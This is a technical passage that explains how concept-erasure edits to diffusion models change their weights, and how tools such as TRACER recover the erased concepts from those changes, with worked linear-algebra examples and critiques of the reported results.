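The row also determines what happens to every other prompt. For any embedding $x$,

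$$\Delta W x=(v^*-Wc)\,(c^TA^{-1}x)$$

so all outputs move along the same line, by an amount that depends on how much $x$ overlaps with the row. The church prompt moves 58% of the way to its replacement. The castle prompt moves 25% of the same distance, even though it is on the retain list. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* proves a general version of this result. With one erased concept, a kept concept moves by at least some fraction of the erased concept's movement, and the fraction grows with their overlap as measured through $A^{-1}$. In the example it is 43%. UCE's retain set is a request that the least-squares fit weighs against the erasure, so it guarantees nothing.

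### Rows, columns and words

The row space of a matrix is the set of all linear combinations of its rows, and the column space is the same for its columns. As with any key or value matrix, ΔW's row space lies in the text-embedding space, where a person can compare it with words. Its column space lies in the key or value space, where a word has a position only after a matrix maps its embedding there.

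UCE leaves the concept in the rows. Because $v_i^*=Wc_i^*$, its change factorises:

$$\Delta W=WM,\qquad M=\sum_{c_i\in F}(c_i^*-c_i)\,c_i^TA^{-1}$$

*Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) similarly writes UCE's solution as the old matrix multiplied on its input side by a factor. The factor does not depend on the layer, so all 32 matrices share it, and the edited model behaves as if the old matrices had received slightly altered text embeddings. CURE's operator also multiplies $W$ on the input side.

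An edit can also multiply $W$ on the output side. Suppose $u$ is a direction of length one in the space of keys, and the developers remove it from every key. The edited matrix is $(I-uu^T)W$, and

$$\Delta W=-u\,(u^TW)$$

In an output-side edit, the removed direction $u$ is the column of ΔW. The row is $u^TW$, which still has 768 entries, but $W$ has distorted it. Suppose $W$ triples the second coordinate and leaves the other two alone. It then turns the church prompt (2, 1, 0) into the key (2, 3, 0). If the developers remove that key's direction, the row of ΔW points along (2, 9, 0). That is 51 degrees from the church prompt but only 13 degrees from a word at (0, 1, 0), which the developers never listed. Comparing the row with word embeddings would therefore identify the wrong word. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* describes an output-side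 edit, since its method takes the forget subspace from activations after cross-attention.

A person could still multiply ΔW by a word's embedding to see how far that word's key moved. This works for edits on either side, but it measures the effect on one word at a time and doesn't recover the direction that the developers removed.

The 32 matrices also have different numbers of outputs, so their changes can't simply be added together. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) gets around this with the product $\Delta W^T\Delta W$, which is a 768 × 768 matrix in every layer, and uses such matrices to identify the erased concept. For a rank-one change $br^T$, the product is $\|b\|^2\,rr^T$, which retains the row $r^T$ but only the length of the column $b$. The product discards the output side, so it suits edits like UCE's better than edits that store the concept there.

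### Protecting other concepts exactly

Several newer designs aim to stop the spillover onto kept concepts, and this changes what the rows of ΔW look like. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* replaces UCE's compromise with a hard condition: ΔW must give zero for every kept embedding. The condition forces the row to be perpendicular to all of them. If $c_\perp$ is the part of the erased embedding that is perpendicular to the kept ones, the smallest change that does the job is

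$$\Delta W=W(c^*-c)\,\frac{c_\perp^T}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert^2}$$

This still has rank one for each concept, and the kept set and the replacement are the same in every layer. In those respects it is as simple as UCE's change, and it moves the erased embedding all the way to its replacement. But the row is now only the leftover part of the concept, and the leftover turns further from the word as the kept set grows. In the three-dimensional example:

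| Edit that erases the church prompt | Row direction in ΔW | Angle to the church prompt |
|---|---|---|
| UCE, no concepts kept | (2, 1, 0) | 0° |
| UCE, castle kept | (4, −1, −3) | 52° |
| Double projections, castle kept | (2, −1, −2) | 63° |
| Double projections, castle and barn kept | (8, −7, −2) | 68° |

An edit has little room in three dimensions, but real embeddings have 768, so the angles in a real model could be much smaller. Better protection for a concept's neighbours should still make the row look less like the concept's name.

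The protection also covers only the listed concepts. If castle is kept but barn is unlisted, the output for the barn prompt at (1, 0, 4) moves twice as far as the output for the church prompt, in the opposite direction. If the erased embedding lies in the span of the kept ones, $c_\perp$ is zero and the formula gives no edit.

The "first projection" in the method's name is a way to choose the replacement. The developers can project the erased embedding onto the span of some safe concepts and use the result as $c^*$, instead of choosing a word such as "building". If the safe concepts and the kept concepts span the same subspace, then $c^*-c=-c_\perp$, and the edited matrix is $W$ times an ordinary projection that deletes the single direction $c_\perp$. This edit would be stronger than CURE's, which only shrinks the concept's directions, and easier to describe, since one list of 768 numbers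 would determine the change in all 32 matrices.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, confine the edit in a similar way but estimate the protected subspace from a large sample. They collect embeddings of everyday captions (or of a painting dataset, when they erase a style), find the main directions by an eigenvalue decomposition, and allow the edit to use only directions in which the sample is weak. Let $N$ be the projection onto those directions and $d=c-c^*$ the difference between the erased embedding and its replacement. For one erased embedding, the change is

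$$\Delta W=-W d\,\frac{(Nd)^T}{\lVert Nd\rVert^2}$$

The row is $Nd$, which depends on both the concept and its replacement. If the developers replace "church" with "building", the row reflects what churches have and buildings lack, minus whatever the sample of captions also contains. Anyone comparing the row with the embedding of "church" would have to account for both subtractions without knowing either.

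HOSE uses three cut-offs for what counts as a weak direction, depending on the layer, because Wei, Li and colleagues believe that early layers handle texture and shape while deeper ones handle meaning. For artistic styles, a direction counts as weak if its eigenvalue is under 0.1% of the largest in the early layers, or under 16% in the deep layers. The text embeddings are the same at every layer, so one erased concept leaves three versions of its row in the weights. With the 16% cut-off, the deep-layer edits are far from being perpendicular to everything in the sample, so "orthogonal" is only an approximate description there.

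After a HOSE edit, the erased embedding and its replacement give identical outputs in every edited matrix, because the change cancels $Wd$ completely. This holds for any concept where $Nd$ isn't zero. Yet when the researchers erased objects one at a time and counted them with an object detector, detections fell by only 64% for tench (a fish) and 56% for cassette players, compared with 97% for parachutes and 90% for churches. The remaining cassette players presumably come from inputs that the formula doesn't cover, such as the varied wording of the test prompts, which a language model wrote.

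Wei, Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between cassette players and electronic devices in general. They also report that erasing tench reduced detections of churches and cassette players by 11 points each. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 images per test, so each 11-point drop would be only four images.

### Rotating the keys

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* takes the output side and multiplies each matrix by a rotation $Q$, which preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Its weight change is

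$$\Delta W=(Q-I)W$$

OCE (the paper's name for its method) differs from earlier methods in the side on which it multiplies the weights and in requiring $Q$ to be a rotation. The paper presents OCE as a break with those methods because it multiplies the weights, whereas they add a change to them. This contrast is smaller than it sounds, since UCE's result can also be written as a multiplication, $W(I+M)$, and a rotation can be written as an addition, as the formula above shows.

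$Q$ is the rotation that best moves the erased concept's keys towards those of an "anchor" (dog for cat, sky for airplane) while leaving other keys where they are, including those for all the words in 30,000 everyday captions. This is a standard fitting problem that an SVD solves in one step.

Rotations are hard to read out of the weights for several reasons. Since $Q^TQ=I$,

$$(QW)^T(QW)=W^TW$$

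so the edited matrix has exactly the same singular values and the same input directions as the original. Someone who compared the two matrices only in those terms would find no edit. ΔW itself isn't zero, but nothing in the method keeps its rank low, because the fit involves thousands of embeddings at once. Each layer also gets its own rotation, calculated from that layer's weights, so the layers don't share a factor as they do in UCE. Even the destination is uncertain: the paper concedes that an erased concept may end up somewhere between concepts and not at its anchor.

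OCE edits only the key matrices, which are 16 of the 32 matrices. The value matrices are unchanged, so they produce the same value vectors for "cat" as before. Yet after OCE erased "cat", CLIP recognised a cat in only 0.15% of the images, against 98.9% for the original model. An edit can therefore suppress an object almost completely while leaving intact the weights that translate its name into visual content.

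### Interventions that leave no weight change

Some methods leave the weights unchanged, so ΔW is zero. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developed for unsafe content, alters activations while the model runs. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a layer's activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction in activation space.

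The method first picks out the features that fire more often and more strongly for prompts with the unwanted concept than for similar prompts without it. It then subtracts those features from the activation and runs the SAE again to see which other features change most. Shi and colleagues call these coupled neurons and treat them as harmless features that happen to overlap with the target. Finally, the method adds up the directions of the target features, removes the part that lies in the span of the coupled neurons' directions, and subtracts the rest from the activation.

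The SAE's dictionary has 3,072 features, four times the width of the layer, and the researchers chose the layer by measuring attention between words of the prompt. Both details suggest that the layer is in the text encoder, not the U-Net. If so, this method changes the text embeddings, whereas an edit to cross-attention leaves them unchanged.

An auditor comparing the two models' weights would find no trace of the intervention, which is in the added code and the SAE. Someone who has those can inspect the list of target features, which may be easier to label than singular directions because SAEs aim for features that each respond to one recognisable thing. The coupled-neuron step makes the edit somewhat harder to interpret, because the subtracted direction no longer matches any single feature. It is a mixture that changes from prompt to prompt, depending on how strongly each feature fires.

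*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes the usual version of value-space erasure, which records the value vector of the target concept and subtracts from each new value vector the part that lies along it. If the method always subtracted the full part, developers could write it into the value matrix $W$ as the output-side edit $(I-uu^T)W$, where $u$ is the recorded vector scaled to unit length. But a gate switches the subtraction on only when the two vectors are similar enough, and no fixed matrix can do that. The recorded vector can also contain structure that other concepts need, such as the look of a cartoon or the general shape of a face.

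### Fine-tuning and the share of weights changed

Das Biswas and colleagues report that ESD modifies 94.65% of the model, while UCE and CURE each modify 2.23%. The smaller figure is the share of weights in the key and value matrices. Novello and Tonello count 19 million weights in these matrices for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture as version 1.4, out of about 860 million in the U-Net. The larger figure fits ESD-u, which trains everything except cross-attention. OCE edits only the keys, so it would modify about 1.1%.

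The share of weights changed depends on which matrices a method edits, not on whether it uses a formula or training. Das Biswas and colleagues list 2.23% for both UCE, which uses a formula, and Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the same matrices by gradient descent. Concept Ablation takes about eight minutes, compared with a second for UCE. The share doesn't measure how complicated the change within those matrices is.

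Training on cross-attention leaves some structure in the weight change ΔW. Each gradient descent step on a key matrix adds a sum of columns times rows, and the rows are the text embeddings of the training prompt. ESD-x trains on the concept's own name, so under plain gradient descent the rows of ΔW would stay within the span of that prompt's 77 embeddings, however long training ran. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, which blurs this pattern. Even so, the concept would be mainly on the input side, where a person could compare it with the embeddings of words.

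This comparison isn't possible for ESD-u, because its edited layers take no text input. Deng and colleagues call a weight change "text-aware" if the matrix receives inputs that match the encodings of words, and "text-agnostic" if it doesn't. The row space of a text-agnostic change still describes the inputs the edit affects, but those inputs are patterns inside a half-finished image, which have no entries in the vocabulary table.

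### Is a small change an interpretable one?

A low-rank change is easier to summarise. For a UCE edit with one erased embedding, the original model and two lists of 768 numbers, $c^*-c$ and the row $c^TA^{-1}$, determine the change in all 19 million weights. This makes comparing the change with words manageable, but a person still has to find the words that match the lists, as with CURE's directions. The row is harder to match because the retain set has turned it away from $c$, the obvious candidate.

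The structure is also invisible in individual weights. Novello and Tonello point out that UCE's erasure and retention terms leave many possible solutions, because the matrix has far more weights than the listed embeddings can determine. UCE uses the solution closest to the old weights, which spreads tiny changes over the whole matrix, so the one direction appears only after an SVD. This choice of solution reflects the formula's preference for small changes, which has nothing to do with churches.

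The erasure method SPACE adds a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so that 80–90% of the entries in the edited key and value matrices of a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, are zero. This sparsity does not make the edit easier to inspect, because the change ΔW is not sparse. Wherever SPACE sets a weight to zero, ΔW is the old weight with its sign reversed. The change is therefore large nearly everywhere, and its rows no longer lie in the span of a few reshaped embeddings.

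Erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL with SPACE affected Picasso's style even more than Van Gogh's. CLIP's accuracy in recognising Van Gogh's style in generated images fell from 100% to 72%, while its accuracy on Picasso, who was not a target, fell from 100% to 58%. UCE left Picasso at 98%, but it hardly erased Van Gogh, whose accuracy fell only to 86%. UCE's formula has the same low rank in this model as in version 1.4, so a change can be simple enough to analyse and still fail to remove the concept.

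The size of an edit is no better a guide to its meaning than its rank. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, the researchers halved every weight in the key and value matrices, and the model went on drawing cats much as before. Slightly rotating the same matrices turned the cats into something else. The researchers conclude that direction carries a concept's meaning and magnitude doesn't. The evidence for that is thin, since they show a few images of one concept, and a rotation that shifts every key at once isn't specific to cats. But the halving is enough to show that a large edit can erase nothing, because ΔW was half of the original weights and affected all 19 million of them.

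## Identifying the erased concept from the weight change

After an edit such as UCE's, the rows of ΔW carry the erased concept, but someone still has to find the word that matches them. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues automated that search with a tool called TRACER. It takes the original weights, the edited weights and a long list of ordinary words, and estimates which words the developers erased. The user doesn't need to know the erasure method or the number of targets, and TRACER doesn't generate any images.

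### From the weight change to a footprint

TRACER subtracts each original matrix from its edited version and ignores relative changes below 10⁻⁸, which are rounding noise. The smallest real edit in the experiments was about ten thousand times larger than that. For each changed matrix it then forms the product $\Delta W^T\Delta W$, which keeps only the input side. For a word with embedding $x$,

$$x^T\Delta W^T\Delta W\,x=\|\Delta W x\|^2$$

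Each word's value is the squared distance by which the edit moved that word's output, so an edit that erases "church" should give "church" a large value.

The products should only be added together for matrices that take the same kind of input. To check this, TRACER runs probe words through the network and records the input to each changed matrix. It classifies a matrix as text-aware if the input for every probe word is closer to that word's own text embedding than to any other probe word's. It puts all text-aware matrices, including the key and value matrices that UCE edits, in one group, and each remaining matrix, called text-agnostic, in a group of its own.

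TRACER adds up the products within each group to get the group's footprint, $G$. Before adding them, it can even out the products' eigenvalues and give heavily edited layers less weight, so that one large change doesn't hide several small but informative ones.

### Matching words to the footprint

TRACER represents each candidate word as a vector in the same space as the footprint. It puts the word into five plain prompts, such as "a photo of a church", runs them through the network and averages the inputs that reach the group's matrices. Those inputs are text embeddings for a text-aware group and activations for a self-attention layer. To record the activations, TRACER pairs each prompt with one fixed noisy latent at several noise levels. The activations let it interpret edits like ESD-u's, which can't be compared with text embeddings.

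The vectors of different words also share a few strong directions, so a word might score well just because its vector is large along them. TRACER can correct for this by dividing each direction by the square root of its average energy over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The first and third have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The average energy is 100 along the first axis and 0.5 along each of the others, so the correction changes these two vectors to (1, 1.41, 0) and (1, 0, 1.41), which lowers their similarity to 0.33. TRACER then scales every vector to length one.

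The score for a set of words $S$ is the fraction of the footprint that they cover together:

$$\phi(S)=\frac{\text{tr}(PGP)}{\text{tr}(G)}$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the span of the words in $S$, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, the footprint $G=\text{diag}(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ has one strong and one weak direction. With this footprint, "church" at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.9. The word "chapel" at (0.8, 0, 0.6) was not erased, but it scores 0.8² × 0.9 = 0.576 because it overlaps with "church". A word along the second axis, such as "parachute" at (0, 1, 0), scores 0.1.

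Ranking the words by these scores would put "chapel" ahead of "parachute". TRACER avoids this by picking the best word and then computing how much each remaining word would add. "Church" and "chapel" together span the first and third axes, which hold 0.9 of the footprint, the same as "church" alone. So "chapel" adds nothing, while "parachute" adds the remaining 0.1. If there are several groups, TRACER puts their gains on a common scale and gives more weight to groups where the leading word stands out.

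After each pick, TRACER also rules out entries whose tokens all appear in the chosen entry, and entries that contain all of the chosen entry's tokens. For example, picking "garbage truck" rules out "truck". This prevents near-duplicates in the list, but if the developers had erased both concepts, TRACER could return only one.

### Deciding when to stop

TRACER has to estimate the number of erased concepts as well. Before each pick it measures how far the leading word stands out from the rest:

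$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{median score}}{\text{75th-percentile score}-\text{median score}}$$

Suppose the top score is initially 0.9, for "church", with a median of 0.05 and a 75th percentile of 0.10, which gives a confidence of 17. After TRACER picks "church", the top score is 0.1, for "parachute", with a median of 0.005 and a 75th percentile of 0.01, so the confidence is 19. After it picks "parachute", the best remaining word might score 0.03, with a median of 0.01 and a 75th percentile of 0.02, so the confidence falls to 2. TRACER picks 96 words, then finds the largest proportional drop in confidence. Here that drop comes after the second pick, so it returns "church" and "parachute".

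Sometimes the confidence rises during the early picks and then falls in stages, because words related to the erased ones are still prominent. In those cases TRACER cuts the list at the first large drop, even if a later drop is larger.

TRACER uses the same measure to choose its settings. It tries 24 combinations, varying choices such as whether to remove what all words share, and keeps the one in which the leading word stands out most. It therefore doesn't need example models whose erased concepts the user already knows.

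### Why a distorted row still identifies the word

In the three-dimensional UCE example, keeping the castle prompt turned the row 52 degrees away from the church prompt. If TRACER scored the prompts against that row without correction, church would get 0.38, barn 0.15 and castle 0.04. The church prompt matches the row poorly, but a search would still find it because the target only has to score higher than the other candidates.

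Someone who knows the editing method can do better than that. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, studied edits that change facts about chosen subjects in a language model. For an editing method called MEMIT, the weight change is

$$\Delta W=RK^T(C+KK^T)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the model's internal vectors for the edited subjects, $R$ holds the required changes in output, and $C$ summarises the knowledge to preserve. UCE's change has the same form, with text embeddings in place of the subject vectors. Sun and colleagues prove that the rows of $\Delta W\,C$ lie in the span of the edited subjects, so multiplying by $C$ undoes the distortion. In the church example, $C$ is the identity matrix plus the castle prompt's contribution:

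$$C=\begin{pmatrix}5&4&2\\4&5&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C\begin{pmatrix}4\\-1\\-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10\\5\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result points exactly along the church prompt, (2, 1, 0).

With this correction, and a list of candidates that included the right answers, they recovered 93–100% of the subjects in batches of 10 to 100. They got the number of edits from the rank of ΔW. They didn't need the exact $C$, since for MEMIT an estimate from about 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000.

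A TRACER user knows neither the erasure method nor the retain set, but TRACER's correction for what all words share partly makes up for this. UCE's formula divides a word's component along each direction that the kept concepts share by roughly that direction's energy among them. TRACER divides a candidate word's component along each direction by the square root of that direction's energy in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary resembles the retain set, both calculations turn the word's vector the same way.

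*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes ways to infer from a classifier's parameters which classes its developers made it forget, so the leak also occurs outside generative models.

### What the tests found

Deng and colleagues tested sixteen erasure methods on three image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1) and two video models (CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1). The methods include fine-tuning, closed-form edits and pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. For objects, the researchers erased up to twenty classes at once, such as church, zebra and violin, and TRACER searched for them among 1,000 class names from ImageNet. Many of these classes are similar, so to find "English springer", for example, TRACER had to distinguish it from over a hundred other dog breeds.

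A result counted as correct only if the set of concepts TRACER returned matched the erased set exactly. For objects in image models, TRACER got every case right in 47 of the 50 combinations of model, method and number of concepts. It scored 94% on the other three, which were ESD with five concepts, the pruning method from *ConceptPrune* (2024) with ten, and UCE on Stable Diffusion 3 with five. For artists' styles, it got every case right in 51 of 52 combinations and scored 92% on the other, ESD with ten artists. The video tests covered one or three objects at a time, and the only errors were with the VideoEraser method on Wan2.1, where TRACER recovered 90% of the three-concept sets.

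Another way to identify erased concepts is to generate images of every candidate with the original and edited models and see which concepts have become harder to recognise. The researchers compared this approach with using the weight change on four erasure methods, ESD, UCE and two closed-form methods, SPEED and ScaPre. For each combination of method and number of erased concepts, they tested 50 edited models, gave both approaches the true number of erased concepts, and measured the share of those concepts that each approach found.

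| Method that made the edit | Judging by images: 1 concept | 3 concepts | 5 concepts | TRACER, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 82% | 33% | 16% | 100% |
| UCE | 92% | 69% | 37% | 100% |
| SPEED | 76% | 60% | 39% | 100% |
| ScaPre | 90% | 79% | 52% | 100% |

Judging by images fails partly because erasure also worsens images of concepts that nobody targeted. Some targets also have little room to get worse, such as cassette players, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 seldom drew recognisably before any edit. The description of this baseline doesn't give the number of images per word, and with 1,000 words a small number would add a lot of noise. The researchers also adapted a test designed to detect whether a particular image was in a model's training data. It did worse than judging by images for ESD and UCE, and about as well for the other two.

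The weight comparison takes seconds. On image models, it was 150 to 137,000 times as fast as the alternatives, depending on the length of the word list and which alternative it was compared with.

Removing parts of TRACER shows which of them matter. With five erased concepts and the true number given, the share of targets found fell as follows:

| Version of TRACER | ESD | UCE | SPEED | ScaPre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
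| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One changed matrix per group | 84.0% | 94.8% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| No correction for what words share | 76.8% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| One ranking, no recalculation after each pick | 56.4% | 78.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% |

A single matrix is enough to find most of the targets, so the mark left by erasure repeats across layers. As expected, UCE loses the least from using one matrix, because its 32 weight changes share a common factor. ESD loses the most when TRACER doesn't recalculate its ranking. ESD's training probably moves related words along with the target, so a single ranking lists words related to the strongest target ahead of the weaker targets.

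The number of erased concepts is also hard to estimate. When TRACER always cut the list at the largest drop in confidence, it recovered the exact set of five concepts in only 64–80% of cases, depending on the method. With fixed settings instead of automatically chosen ones, it recovered the exact set in 78–92% of cases. The complete version of TRACER recovered every set.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For ConceptPrune with five concepts, the paper reports that TRACER recovered the exact set every time but got the number of concepts right only 98% of the time, which can't both be true of the same models. ESD with five concepts is at 94% in the main results and 100% in the ablations. These gaps are small, but the result for the largest sets may be weaker than it looks, because the paper describes the pool of erased objects as twenty classes in one place and calls it "Imagenette-50"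 in another. If the pool has twenty classes, only one set of twenty exists, and a closed-form method would produce the same edited model each time. The 100% scores for UCE and ScaPre at that size would then each come from a single edited model.

Deng and colleagues also excluded settings in which an erasure method no longer erased well or damaged the model, so ESD and several other methods have no results for erasing more than five object concepts. TRACER's accuracy on failed edits is therefore unknown.

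### Which kinds of edit leave a readable mark

TRACER scores near-perfectly on edits to very different parts of the model. UCE edits cross-attention, AdvUnlearn (*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2024) edits the text encoder, and *ConceptPrune* prunes within the feed-forward layers, which process each image location separately.

Pruning can also reveal the erased concept, even though it adds no direction for it. ConceptPrune scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives during prompts about the concept. It zeroes a weight if this score is high for its row and higher than the weight's score on similar prompts without the concept. If the concept is a church, for example, the zeroed weights sit mostly in columns whose inputs are strong when the model draws a church. Those columns have large entries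 in $\Delta W^T\Delta W$, so a word that activates the same inputs gets a high score.

A video method by Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, is closer to UCE. It runs the model on five pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, averages the differences in activation, and cleans up the result to get a direction $r$. It then multiplies a weight matrix on the input side, so that

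$$\Delta W=-\lambda\,W\,\frac{rr^T}{\|r\|^2}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The change has rank one and its row is $r$, which is a direction in the network's activations, so comparing it with text embeddings wouldn't work. TRACER records each word's activations at that layer and identified every set of objects erased with this method.

Deng and colleagues report 90–100% recovery for VideoEraser but don't explain where the weight change came from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *VideoEraser* that their method "requires no model updates", since it adjusts the prompt's embeddings and the noise estimates while the model runs. If the weights don't change, ΔW is zero and TRACER has nothing to analyze.

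They cite CURE but didn't test it. In principle, the erased concept should be readable from CURE's weight change, because without a retain set that change is $-WP_f$, whose rows lie in the span of the forget prompts' embeddings. But the worked example suggests close neighbours might cause trouble. If $W$ is the identity and CURE erases the two church prompts at $\alpha=2$, the prompt at (2, 1, 0) covers 0.87 of the footprint, the castle prompt 0.86, and the barn prompt only 0.03. The castle prompt scores high because it lies close to the direction the church prompts share. TRACER would have to separate the castle prompt from the one at (2, 1, 0) by removing what all words have in common.

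The tests also don't include any edit that multiplies the weights on the output side. In the earlier example of such an edit, the church prompt would score only 0.40 without correction, while the unlisted word at (0, 1, 0) would score 0.95.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* rotates keys, which creates a different problem. A rotation that moves the key for "cat" onto the key for "dog" turns every key in that plane by the same angle, so "dog" could score as high as "cat". The method counteracts this by keeping the keys for everyday captions fixed, and many of those captions presumably mention dogs. Only a test would show which effect is stronger.

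### What a match proves

When TRACER correctly identifies "church" as the erased concept, it shows that the weight change contains enough information to identify the edit's target, but not that the edit stopped the model from generating churches. In *Forget-It-All* (2026), another paper from Deng's group, researchers used a method called MACE to erase ten classes at once from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A classifier still recognised the erased objects in 78.2% of the images, against 90.3% for the original model. MACE had barely worked, yet TRACER identified all ten targets every time when tested on MACE edits of that size. The two papers used the same base model but may have used different settings.

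Matching the weight change to a concept doesn't show that the model stored the concept in the edited layer. Edits to the text encoder, cross-attention layers and feed-forward layers can all target the concept of a church, and the weight change appears in whichever layers the developers chose to edit.

TRACER can't distinguish erasing a concept from teaching it, because $\Delta W^T\Delta W$ is the same for ΔW and −ΔW. An edit that suppresses churches has the same footprint as an equal and opposite edit that strengthens them. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights in directions that people can name. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found that the leading directions of the weight change after fine-tuning CLIP on a dataset of flower photographs matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". *What Lurks Within?* (2025) compares shared diffusion models with their base models to detect which celebrities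 or characters their makers added, again without generating images, and tested the method on 690 models from Civitai.

TRACER's stopping rule always returns at least one word if any weights have changed. If a developer had only fine-tuned a model to draw better hands, TRACER would still produce a list of "erased" concepts. The published tests include no models fine-tuned for purposes other than erasure, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Users might be able to recognize a false alarm by its low confidence score, but Deng and colleagues don't propose a threshold.

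### Missing originals and missing words

TRACER needs the weights from before the edit. Those are available when someone edits a public model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a developer may edit its own model before releasing it. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) says that the company fine-tunes its models to suppress "certain concepts" before release, to prevent misuse. The company measured the effect by comparing the fine-tuned models with earlier checkpoints, but those checkpoints aren't among the FLUX.2 models it released, so an outsider can't compute the weight change.

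Research on language models suggests that the original weights may not always be needed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) inferred the object of an edited fact from the edited weights alone, with high accuracy. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the leading singular vectors of the weight change to detect behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. When they applied the same analysis to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

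The target also has to be on the word list, or TRACER can at best return a related word. The accuracy tests for objects used the list of 1,000 class names, which contained every erased object. The researchers also built a list of 73,406 entries by adding an English dictionary, and used about 70,000 of them to measure speed. They don't report accuracy separately for the longer list, which has many more synonyms and near-synonyms that could be returned instead of the right answer.

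For targets that aren't on a list, they describe an extension that builds phrases of up to three words from the text encoder's vocabulary. They warn that it may stop at a phrase shorter than the real target, and none of their tables shows how often it succeeds.

### Auditing a claim or exposing a person

An auditor could use TRACER to check a developer's account of an edit. If a company says it erased ten artists at their request, the list TRACER returns should contain those ten names. A missing name would be a reason to question that account, and an extra name might be a target the company hadn't disclosed. The auditor would still have to generate images to find out whether the erasure worked.

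Deng and colleagues present the tool as an attack, and their example is a company that erases a few people's faces to protect their privacy. The original model can still draw those people, but an attacker can't tell from it who asked for removal. With a list recovered from the weights, the attacker would know who they are and which erasures to try to undo. The paper doesn't test faces because, in preliminary checks, methods that erased them also damaged unrelated images. The closest evidence is the results for artists, which suggest that a list of artists who opted out would be easy to recover. The paper's set-up also mentions a benchmark of prompts for explicit content, but the paper reports no identification results for it.

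Sun and colleagues describe the same two uses for language models. They propose that regulators use their method to check what an update was for, and they give developers a defence against it. The defence mixes the vectors of unrelated subjects into the update, so that the rows of ΔW point partly towards those subjects while the edit has the same effect on its real targets. At a moderate strength, the true subjects' average rank among the candidates worsened from about 51st, nearly the best possible average for a batch of 100, to about 394th. At a higher strength, the edits began to fail and the model's general abilities suffered.

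The researchers prove that no one can tell from the weight change alone whether a developer has used this defence. A developer could therefore use it to hide the names of people who asked for removal, but could also use it to hide an undeclared target from an auditor. Deng and colleagues didn't test TRACER against this kind of defence. It would probably work on UCE too, because UCE's formula is close to MEMIT's.

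## Describing what remains in ordinary words

TRACER recovers the name of an erased concept, but it can't show whether the edited model still draws that concept. Another kind of analysis starts from a known concept and needs the weights of only one model. It searches for a mixture of ordinary words that makes the model draw, say, a church. The most heavily weighted words in the mixture then describe what churches are connected to in that model.

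### A concept as a mixture of words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, developed the method, which they call Conceptor, for models that nobody had edited. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 100 pictures of a concept, such as "a painter", and searched for a vector of the form

$$v=\sum_i\alpha_iv_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

Each $v_i$ is the token embedding of one vocabulary entry, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The vector $v$ is a fitted embedding, and $c(v)$ stands for the text embeddings of a prompt that contains it. The search adds noise $\epsilon$ to the pictures and adjusts the weights to minimise the U-Net's error in estimating that noise:

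$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c(v),t)\big\|^2$$

Textual inversion minimises the same error, but its vector can be anything. Conceptor allows only mixtures of words.

The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, which is a lot of separate weights to fit to 100 pictures. Chefer and colleagues instead train a small network that takes a word's embedding and outputs its weight, so words with similar embeddings tend to get similar weights. The final vector keeps only the 50 words with the largest weights, and training penalizes the angle between this vector and the full mixture to bring them closer together.

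Some of the associations wouldn't appear in a dictionary. When the researchers lowered the weight of "stork" in the mixture for "crane", the structure of the machine in the picture changed. A camel took its texture and colour from "cashmere". The researchers also removed words one at a time from the mixture for "painter" and found that 67 of 100 pictures depended on the name of at least one famous artist, although the prompt named nobody.

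The mixtures also reproduce the concepts fairly well. Over 188 concepts, pictures made from the mixtures had an FID of 9.8 against pictures made from the concepts' names. Two batches of pictures made from the names had an FID of 7.1 against each other, which is about the lowest score the mixtures could get. Chefer and colleagues also tried rebuilding the pictures from the 50 strongest directions in the U-Net's activations, but the FID was 19.8 and they couldn't find a coherent meaning in the directions. CURE's singular directions have the same problem. A mixture of words avoids it because every word already has a meaning.

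### Why no weight is negative

A negative weight on a word would be hard to interpret. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) break CLIP's representations of images into words. They point out that "day" has an opposite but "tiger" doesn't. They also found that antonyms aren't negatives of each other in CLIP's space, so subtracting "day" doesn't amount to adding "night".

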